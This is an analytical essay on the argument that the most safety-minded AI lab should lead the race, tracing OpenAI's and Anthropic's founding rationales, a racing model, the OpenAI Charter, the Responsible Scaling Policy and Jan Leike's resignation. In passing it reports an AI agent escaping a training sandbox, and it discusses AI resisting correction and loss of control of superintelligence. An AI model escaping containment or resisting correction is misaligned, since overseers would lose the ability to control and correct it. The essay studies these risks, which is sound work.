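# The argument that the safest AI lab should lead, and the charge that it rests on optimism bias

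## The argument and the founding of OpenAI, 2015–2020

The safest-lab argument is the claim that an AI developer that cares more about safety than its rivals reduces total risk by staying at or near the front of the race. Several companies have used it to justify building a technology that their own founders call dangerous. One of its earliest written forms is an email of May 25, 2015, from Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would receive startup-like pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation."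 The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, and Tech Emails, an online archive, lists it among the documents of Musk v. Altman, the later lawsuit between the two men.

OpenAI, which came out of this conversation, became a frontier lab, one of the few companies able to build the most capable AI models of the day. Its founders feared the technology for two reasons. A system far more capable than people might pursue a goal that nobody intended and resist correction, which researchers call the control problem. Or the system might do exactly what its owner wanted, which would give the owner more power than any government. Musk's worry about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was mostly the second. In February 2016 he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy."

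The two fears call for opposite precautions. Spreading the technology widely limits what any one owner can do with it, but also increases the number of people who could make a fatal mistake. Over much of its early history, OpenAI moved from spreading the technology towards limiting who could have it.

### The premises and the condition

Altman's email skips most of the steps. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

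1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not this lab takes part.
2. Who builds it changes the chance of catastrophe.
3. This lab is safer than the developer that would otherwise lead.
4. The lab's entry does not speed up the race by more than the world gains from it.
5. The lab will use its position for safety, even when that costs it something.

A little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Let g be the safety gap, meaning how much lower the chance of catastrophe is if this lab leads than if a rival does. Let q be the chance that entering makes this lab the leader. Let s be the reduction in risk that the lab brings about in its rivals when one of them leads, for instance because they copy its precautions. And let a be the acceleration cost, the risk added for everyone because one more strong competitor makes the whole field move faster. If the lab enters, the world pays a for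 certain. With probability q it gets g in return, and with probability 1 − q it gets s. Entering therefore lowers total risk only if

**q·g + (1 − q)·s > a**

As an invented example, suppose g is 10 percentage points, q is 0.3, s is 2 points and a is 3 points. The left side is 3 + 1.4 = 4.4, which is more than 3, so entry lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.4 points.

The result is easy to reverse. If the safety gap is 5 points instead of 10, the left side falls to 2.9 and the lab does slight harm by existing. If rivals learn nothing from the lab, so that s is zero, its entry has no net effect. A founder can therefore be right about being more careful than Google and still be wrong to start a company. The inequality also assumes the technology is inevitable, because it compares one builder with another. If nobody else would have built it, the proper comparison is with a world without it.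 The promise to use the lead for safety is already counted in g, which depends on what the lab does once it leads, not on what its founders intended.

Of the four quantities, the acceleration caused by an extra lab is probably the hardest to measure, since nobody can observe how the race would have gone without it. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens by suggesting that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. This is a reporter's tentative judgement, but better evidence is scarce.

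### Openness as the first remedy

The founders considered whether they could trust themselves. In June 2015, Altman proposed making safety "a first-class requirement", putting five people in charge of how the technology would be used, and paying researchers partly in Y Combinator stock so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. In November, he added a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the lab released anything that might endanger humanity. Musk disliked the stock arrangement because he thought it confused the incentives it was meant to improve.

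When OpenAI announced itself on December 11, 2015, its public case was that AI should be widely distributed. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which Scott Alexander published on his blog Slate Star Codex six days later, quotes the announcement's aim that AI be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible," along with an interview that Musk and Altman gave to the journalist Steven Levy. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said it would be open source, so everyone could use it, not just Google. Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would do the same. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

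Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain to worry about. He instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to be confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race, because skipping the tests is faster. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving that side an advantage. Alexander argued that publishing the research would remove this advantage. If Dr. Good worked out the principles and posted them before building the final system, Dr. Amoral could download them and launch a system right away, so the most careless person in the world would determine how soon it was running.

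Alexander granted that the objection depends on how AI develops. If progress is slow and control is easy, many people end up with roughly equal systems, and then it does matter who owns them. The objection applies if there is a "hard takeoff", a jump from weak to superhuman AI too quick for anyone to correct mistakes. Alexander had also heard from people in the field that competition was increasing, and suspected that OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who saw no other way to get safety research done in time.

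A reply exists, though the public had to wait eight years for it. On January 2, 2016, Musk forwarded to the other founders an email from a correspondent, name blacked out, who cited Alexander's post and asked for counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered the same morning and offered hardly any. Sutskever restated the hard-takeoff worry accurately and then wrote that, as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open." The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and it was "totally OK to not share the science." Sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes." Musk's answer was "Yup." OpenAI (2024), in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, published the exchange to show that Musk had never expected it to give AGI away. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people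 across most work.)

The plan was not entirely secret. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, prepared an answer for a *Wired* fact checker acknowledging that OpenAI might one day hold back a dangerous technology. Still, Sutskever's email conceded Alexander's point, which weakened the case that OpenAI was safer than Google. Openness had been the visible difference between the two. Without it, the case rested on the character of the people in charge and the rules that bound them.

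### Who would control it

Those people were soon arguing about this question because OpenAI needed money. By 2017 its researchers had concluded that progress depended on running very large experiments quickly. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces a memo of July 12, 2017, in which Sutskever set out what the "business of building safe AGI" would require. OpenAI needed to get the best results in the field every year, go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. Sutskever also wrote that it needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage," although the concern nineteen months earlier had been that one organisation would get too far ahead.

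Donations would not pay for this, so the founders negotiated over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship." They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, could become such a dictator, and saw no sense in building a company where Musk could become one instead.

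They also had doubts about Altman. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and said they could not fully trust his judgment because the reasons he gave for wanting the chief executive's title kept changing. They admitted that they had not pressed the question of control because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over, and he left OpenAI in February 2018.

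OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish while it was fighting Musk in court, so the selection favours its side. The September letter is still good evidence because it is unflattering to everyone in it, including its authors. It bears directly on g. Altman's 2015 argument compared OpenAI with Google as if each had a fixed character. Two years later, two of the founders thought that OpenAI under the wrong terms might be no safer than Google, which it was founded to beat.

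The same correspondence shows how confident they were about the technical side. Sutskever's July memo promised to "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, by the end of August, but researchers were still working on them years later. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on a trajectory to solving safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. That forecast failed too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

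Brockman also wrote in his January email, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and said that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. But he called for custom chips, a massive data center and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

### The racing model

Theorists had studied this tension before OpenAI existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams draws its capability at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

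A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's safe AI as no better than a catastrophe. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is small, a team can improve its position a lot by skimping on safety.

The authors then solved for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e·n), or zero once μ reaches e·n. If every team knows every capability, it is 1 − μ/(e·(n + 1)), provided μ is no larger than e. With μ and e both set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

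| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

So a third team adds 17 percentage points of risk in one case and 8 in the other, a simplified illustration of the risk from acceleration. Even when rivalry is milder (e = 0.5), and two teams that know nothing of each other's strength would take no risks, adding a third raises the chance of disaster from zero to one in three.

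The authors were surprised that knowing teams' capabilities could increase the risk. When capabilities are public, the leader can take only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, so it takes little when the second team is close. However, if each team knows only its own capability, and skill counts for a lot, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill counts for little (a low μ). Having no team know any capability, even its own, is never riskier than public or private knowledge.

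The model leaves a large gap as a test of the safest-lab argument because it assumes that every team cares equally about avoiding disaster. The safety gap between teams is therefore zero by assumption, and a new team can only add competition. A defender of OpenAI could accept every result and answer that OpenAI was founded to add a team that cared more about safety than the others.

The point about enmity is harder to answer. In the model, teams cut corners because they cannot bear to see someone else win, and OpenAI's founders started from the conviction that it would be very bad if Google won. That belief gives a lab its reason to enter the race, but also makes the race dangerous once it has entered. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early critical essay, argued on practical grounds that safe AI is likely to take longer than merely capable AI, so anything that hurries a team makes a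 safe outcome less likely, and that OpenAI's published results helped less careful groups catch up.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams, agreeing on common aims and, above all, encouraging groups to merge.

### The Charter and its assist clause

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 contains something close to that advice. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on how AGI changes society, and that advocacy for policy and safety would not be enough. It also expected to publish less of its research in future, as Sutskever had foreseen. But it was worried about a late-stage race without time for precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first.

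This assist clause is a serious answer to the racing objection. A leader with a rival close behind must choose between safety and speed, and the clause removes the rival when that choice matters most. In the model, it takes away one team and sets that team's enmity to zero. The clause also follows from the safest-lab argument. If the project in front is as careful as one's own, g is close to zero and there is nothing to gain by overtaking it, so a lab that keeps racing has some other reason for wanting to win.

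The clause still leaves OpenAI free to race a careless leader, though, and OpenAI decides whether a leader is careless. The Charter gives no test for "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious" and names no outside judge. Its "typical triggering condition" is a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but somebody has to estimate that chance. Success means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and informed people can disagree for years about whether that threshold has been met. OpenAI left the form of the assistance to case-by-case agreements. Two labs could both adopt the clause and never stop racing, because each sincerely believed it was the safer one.

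The promise remained OpenAI's stated policy for several years. In March 2019 the company created a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented both the cap and the assist clause as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

There is no public record that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause. The closest event was in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and approached Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded its rival Anthropic. According to 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), a Chinese article that relays Reuters' reporting, the board offered Amodei the post of chief executive and raised a merger of the two companies. Amodei declined both. The board was looking for a new chief in a crisis, and nobody involved is on record as citing the Charter. In September 2026 OpenAI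 disclosed several weeks of joint safety work with Anthropic and Google (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026), but all three went on competing.

It is doubtful that the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, is a new statement of OpenAI's guiding principles, and the assist clause is not among them. Altman instead expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the promise to step aside. Altman's text neither mentions nor repeals the clause, which fits poorly with its pledge to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change.

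Keeping such a promise might now bring legal trouble too. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes an antitrust complaint in which four consumers allege, based on the companies' own public statements, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to slow AI down. The allegation is unproven, but any lab that stopped competing to help a rival would have to expect a similar one.

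Altman and Brockman proposed OpenAI's most recent remedy on November 30, 2026. All labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and a lab would have to prove its safeguards before passing each threshold, but none would have to step aside. They argued that the rules must be shared because cautious labs would otherwise fall behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost." Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

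## Anthropic's case for building at the frontier, 2021–2024

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned with six senior colleagues, and early in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Seven more OpenAI staff soon followed. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Perrigo cites one person who spoke with Amodei at the time and said Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman. Amodei told Perrigo that the founders trusted each other, and declined to say whether this meant he had not trusted others at OpenAI.

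The founders gave a milder account in public. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, described a "focused research bet" by people who already agreed about AI and safety. Dario added that they had been making this bet inside a larger organisation and wanted an organisation that made all its strategic decisions around the bet.

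If Anthropic's founders really distrusted OpenAI's leaders, they were repeating OpenAI's own reasoning about Google. Armstrong and colleagues had advised teams to merge, but the safest-lab argument had now twice led people to form a new one. This could continue indefinitely, because any group that thinks itself more careful than the leader can use the same argument. Still, if OpenAI's leaders had become careless, staying would have meant helping them win.

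The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, so its board may weigh a public mission against investors' returns. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares, was due to choose three of the five directors by November 2024. Perrigo concluded that power still lay with a small group that answered to nobody outside it.

### Why safety research might need large models

Anthropic published its full case in March 2023, in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It starts from scaling laws, the finding (partly the founders' own) that models improve predictably when developers train them with more computation and data. Anthropic inferred that AI might match people at most intellectual work within a decade, and said that nobody knew how to make such systems behave reliably. It then gave four reasons for doing safety research on the largest models:

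1. Many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models.
3. Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will have to come from large models.

Amodei gave examples of the middle two. At OpenAI in 2018 he had worked on "debate", a method in which two models argue and a person judges between them. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that attempts to use it were repeatedly limited by the quality of the models, which have to argue coherently for a person to judge them. On scale, he told the Future of Life Institute that a model with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) always failed at adding three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got 70 or 80 percent right. The models' general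 skill at predicting text had improved smoothly over the same range. A dangerous ability might appear just as abruptly, with no sign of it in smaller models.

Anthropic admitted that safety-motivated work on large models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it argued that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. It called the choice a balancing act and said it would soon make commitments that outsiders could check.

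Anthropic also wrote that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". This admission concerns only its forecast that AI will advance quickly, which people who build AI might well overrate. It does not cover the belief that Anthropic is a safer builder than its rivals, which a founder has the most reason to want to hold.

### Three scenarios and a promise

How much a careful lab can do depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which Anthropic said it did not know. In its optimistic scenario, existing training methods are already largely sufficient and catastrophic failures are unlikely. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly smarter than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would then be to prove the danger and "sound the alarm".

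The safest-lab argument applies mainly to the intermediate scenario, in which safety is difficult but achievable. Anthropic itself conceded that if safety is easy, the stakes of anything it does are much lower. If safety is impossible, a careful developer's system is as deadly as a careless one's, and every month of acceleration does harm. A frontier lab could then justify itself only by warning others of the danger.

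Anthropic knew that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. It therefore promised to "always act under the assumption" that the pessimistic scenario might hold until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. The rule is demanding as written, but Anthropic did not define sufficient evidence and would itself decide when it had enough.

Amodei declined to put probabilities on the scenarios, but told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would worry if interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) showed that training moves problems around instead of removing them. A year later he told Perrigo that in the worst case he wanted "very strong evidence" to take to governments, and that a warning of clear and present danger would not yet be credible.

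### Access, staying near, and leading

Discussions of Anthropic often conflate the claims that safety researchers need access to frontier models, that a safety-minded company should stay near the frontier, and that it should lead. Each step from access to leadership probably accelerates AI development further, so each needs its own justification.

All four of Anthropic's reasons support having access to capable models more than they support staying near the frontier. Debate needs models above a certain level of skill, but once models have reached it, the previous year's models are good enough. Studying the effects of scale takes a family of similar models in several sizes, but the largest doesn't have to be the largest in the world. The dangers that appear only near human level, together with the need for evidence, make a better case for staying close, because a lab two years behind would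 discover such a danger two years after another lab had released a model that had it.

None of the four reasons requires a lab to put the best product on the market. A lab that wants to find a danger before anyone releases it does need to have the strongest model first, and one could stretch that into a case for leading, but the lab could keep the model in-house.

If access to models is what matters, an alternative to building them is for other companies to let outside researchers in. Anthropic argued in a footnote that it had to develop its own systems because interpretability, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning all require more than the ability to send a model questions. That is true of ordinary customer access, but it does not rule out deeper access, such as a secure room where outsiders can inspect and retrain a rival's model. Amodei told the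 Future of Life Institute that academics could do some safety work, including part of interpretability, with limited or no access to large models.

Deeper access also has problems. The model's owner has to agree to it and can withdraw it, especially after an embarrassing finding. Giving more people access also raises the risk of theft. And an outsider cannot make the company use the research, which is perhaps Anthropic's best answer. *Core views* says that research alone is not enough and that somebody must build an organisation able to put it into real systems quickly. The founders' history supports this argument. They already had deep access at OpenAI, where they had helped to build GPT-3, but they left because they wanted control over what a company does with such models.

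In 2023 Amodei accepted $100 million as the rough cost of a frontier model, and in 2024 he expected the figure to reach about $1 billion that year and perhaps $10 billion in the following generation. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic could work with weaker models if frontier ones became too expensive, but he doubted that it would learn enough that way. A company that stays near the frontier has to attract investors and customers, who prefer the best model, so it tends to end up trying to lead, whatever its founders wanted. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, was cheerful about this. He told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money."

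### The race to the top

A separate argument for being at the frontier is that success brings influence. In July 2023 Amodei appeared before a US Senate subcommittee and, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), gave three reasons why someone so worried about AI would build it: the benefits would be profound, the technology would pass to adversaries if the United States gave it up, and the best remedies for powerful AI often involve powerful AI. The point about adversaries is a reason for America to have frontier labs, but not for Anthropic to be one of them, since OpenAI and Google were already there.

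The testimony also called the safety features of Claude 2, Anthropic's new model, a contribution to a "race to the top". By this Amodei means that a successful, careful company pushes its rivals to copy its safety practices. On the Dwarkesh Podcast the following week, he said that Anthropic had used its interpretability research to recruit people, and that other companies noticed what they were missing and began doing interpretability too. Part of the plan, he said, was "paradoxically to make other organizations more like us." He thought this worked less well for cybersecurity, because a company has to do much of that work quietly, so its rivals don't see work they might envy.

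This influence on rivals is the term s in the inequality that determines when entry lowers risk. If s is large, the argument would hold even for a lab that never wins.

The best evidence for Anthropic's case is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it published in September 2023. The policy ties the development and release of stronger models to safety measures, using a series of AI Safety Levels. Amodei described these levels that November in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, and put the models of the day at level 2. A model reaches level 3 when it would give practical help to someone trying to cause a catastrophe with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would then neither release that model nor train stronger ones until it had security good enough to stop thieves without state backing, and a public version that reveals nothing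 dangerous even when world experts try to extract it. Jared Kaplan, another founder, told City AM in October 2023 that he hoped competitors would adopt similar policies.

Other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic later counted more than 16 companies that had committed to safety plans ahead of the Paris AI summit. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, though critical of the company, also calls the RSP the first of its kind and describes other companies as following suit.

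OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies after Anthropic did, but not necessarily because of it. Amodei told the UK summit that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had first suggested such policies. Seven leading companies, including Anthropic, had also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, which included testing. So OpenAI and Google DeepMind had another source for the idea and were under government pressure to act on it. Anthropic probably sped up adoption, since a finished policy is easier to copy than a suggestion, and Amodei had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time for three months producing one. But s counts only what rivals did because of Anthropic, and nobody has produced internal evidence from OpenAI or Google showing how much that was.

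The value of the copies is also unclear. Every company wrote its own thresholds, decides whether its models have crossed them, and can rewrite the document. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that the process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" and that governments had to back it with rules. Amodei agreed at least in part, calling RSPs a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it. He had told the Senate that mandatory tests might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. The worry about rewriting was fair, since version 3.0 of Anthropic's own policy dropped the explicit references to pausing, as PC Gamer reported.

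### Had Anthropic promised to stay behind?

In its first years, Anthropic seemed to intend to stay near the frontier without leading it. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute in March 2022 that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations'. He said Anthropic should work on models "reasonably close to state of the art" and avoid stirring up hype.

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had the first version of Claude, and Amodei chose to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Perrigo estimates that the decision to wait cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The decision is the best evidence from this period that the company would give something up for safety, which the argument requires. It also shows that one company's restraint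 can achieve little when a competitor is only months behind.

Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration, and that once it had happened "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier." This is a reasonable point about Anthropic's share of the blame, since a company that joins a race already under way adds less to it. But every later entrant can say the same, and their small contributions add up.

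On March 4, 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3. In its announcement, Anthropic said that Opus, the largest version, outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence." Anthropic also hypothesized that being at the frontier is the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Willison (2024) wrote in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* that no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since GPT-4's release.

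The announcement upset people who thought Anthropic had promised otherwise. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had understood from Amodei that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from later that year. In the discussion thread *Anthropic release Claude 3*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern similarly recalled coming away from an October 2022 conversation with Amodei with the impression that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to release better ones first. Critics in the thread compared this with a leaked pitch in which Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

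An Anthropic employee answered that they had never had this impression, even before joining. They described a looser strategy of thinking carefully about when to release and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. Since the RSP, they wrote, the rule had been to scale as fast as the safety measures allowed. Others pointed out that Claude 3 barely moved the frontier. Anthropic mainly compared it with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, but a newer version of GPT-4 beat Claude 3 on every benchmark for which both had scores. Anthropic had acknowledged those higher scores in a footnote.

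Gwern thought both stories could be true, because a company can be far ahead in private and still hold back its releases. A critic doubted that investors would provide billions on those terms.

Nobody has found a public promise that Anthropic broke, so on this evidence that charge is too strong. But two people who spoke to Amodei came away with the same belief, and Anthropic's releases before Claude 3 were consistent with it. The belief also helped the company, since engineers who worry about a race would rather work for a lab that stays out of it. If the plan changed after ChatGPT, as one participant guessed, Anthropic could have said so.

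*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the release, argued that it was good for safety whatever anyone had expected. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge what it liked and attract more investors. Several equal competitors would split the investment and expect smaller profits, leaving less money for the race. This argument supports being near the front, but it assumes that Anthropic's money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Participants in the Claude 3 thread doubted that, and one of Anthropic's defenders there agreed that most of it would not have. A reply to the post said it missed the main complaint, that Amodei had misled an investor. When Anthropic launched its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024, it still had not said publicly what, if anything, it had committed to.

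## Jan Leike's resignation and the charge of optimism bias, 2024–2025

Any promise Anthropic made to stay behind the frontier was private, but OpenAI made a specific safety promise in public. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over four years. (Compute is computing power, mostly specialised chips.) Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, who headed OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported that Leike called the commitment "the largest investment in alignment ever made" and thought it probably exceeded everything humanity had spent on alignment until then.

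Ten months later, both men left. On May 17, 2024, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, so its research kept getting harder to do. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved them to other work.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said its computing budget never came close to the promised 20 percent. OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Five sources said the shortage grew worse after the board tried and failed to dismiss Altman in November 2023, a move Sutskever had supported. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. In April 2026 Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, summarised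 a *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

Whether OpenAI broke its pledge depends partly on how one reads it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether to expect a steady share of the compute or, say, 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI was on schedule under the second reading. It had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so Leike's team was not necessarily due the full 20 percent. But a company that planned to deliver most of the compute later would have little reason to disband the main team after ten months. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

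Altman and Brockman answered Leike in a statement printed in full in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They thanked him, pointed to the work that had gone into releasing GPT-4 safely, and said it was fine if meeting OpenAI's safety bar delayed future releases. "There's no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI," they wrote, so they would rely on rigorous testing and learn from experience. That is a respectable view of safety research, since methods designed for imaginary systems may not suit real ones, but their statement did not mention the 20 percent.

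Leike accused OpenAI of having the wrong priorities, not of optimism bias, the tendency to expect better outcomes for one's own projects than the evidence supports. His statement is evidence that a lab can keep believing it puts safety first after it has stopped doing so. Tech Brew's summary contains another example. According to notes Amodei took at OpenAI, his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019 was the promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a project. Amodei now runs a competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his account. Still, both cases count against the premise that a lab will use its position for safety even when that means giving something up.

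Within weeks Leike had joined Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024), so he had evidently not given up on working inside a frontier lab. He may have trusted Anthropic more, or he may only have needed its chips. Sutskever's departure is harder to interpret. According to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, he said he was "confident" that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Yet he had earlier compiled memos on Altman's conduct, including one that opened with a list whose first item was "Lying", and after leaving he founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence.

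### What the founders have said

Critics of the labs make a broader charge than Leike did: every lab in the race believes itself the safest, they cannot all be right, and so the belief must come from bias. The founders' own words fit this less neatly than one might expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was studying the control problem before OpenAI existed, collected these remarks in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It:

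| Company | Founder | In the founder's own words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Shane Legg | Chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation: "somewhere between 10 and 25 percent" |
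| xAI | Elon Musk | "you can either be a spectator or a participant. I'd rather be a participant." |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | "The beliefs and desires of the first AGIs will be extremely important." |

None of the five claims to be the safest. The comparisons with rivals come from other sources. Altman wrote in a 2015 email that he wanted someone other than Google to be first, and Sutskever put the word "safe" in his new company's name. The most explicit comparison is in a text, apparently Anthropic's own, that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted. According to that text, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the field to developers who care less about safety. When Legg and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, there were hardly any rivals to compare it with.

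In 2015 Musk wanted a counterweight to Google, but by June 2025 he was saying that AI was coming whether or not he took part, that it would "most likely" be good, and that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. If he meant this, at least one founder is racing to build AI without the belief that critics attribute to optimism bias.

The record supports a narrower pattern, in which people start a lab because they think they will be safer than the lab they are trying to beat or have just left. OpenAI's founders thought so about Google, and Anthropic's probably thought so about OpenAI. These beliefs can all be true, because Anthropic may be safer than OpenAI and OpenAI safer than Google. They conflict only if OpenAI's leaders still think their lab is the safest after the departure of Anthropic's founders, and neither group has much reason to say publicly that the other is safer.

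### If nobody can make it safe

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, so anyone who builds one with current methods will lose control of it. If they are right, being the most careful builder barely helps, and their objection would hold even if the founders judged each other perfectly.

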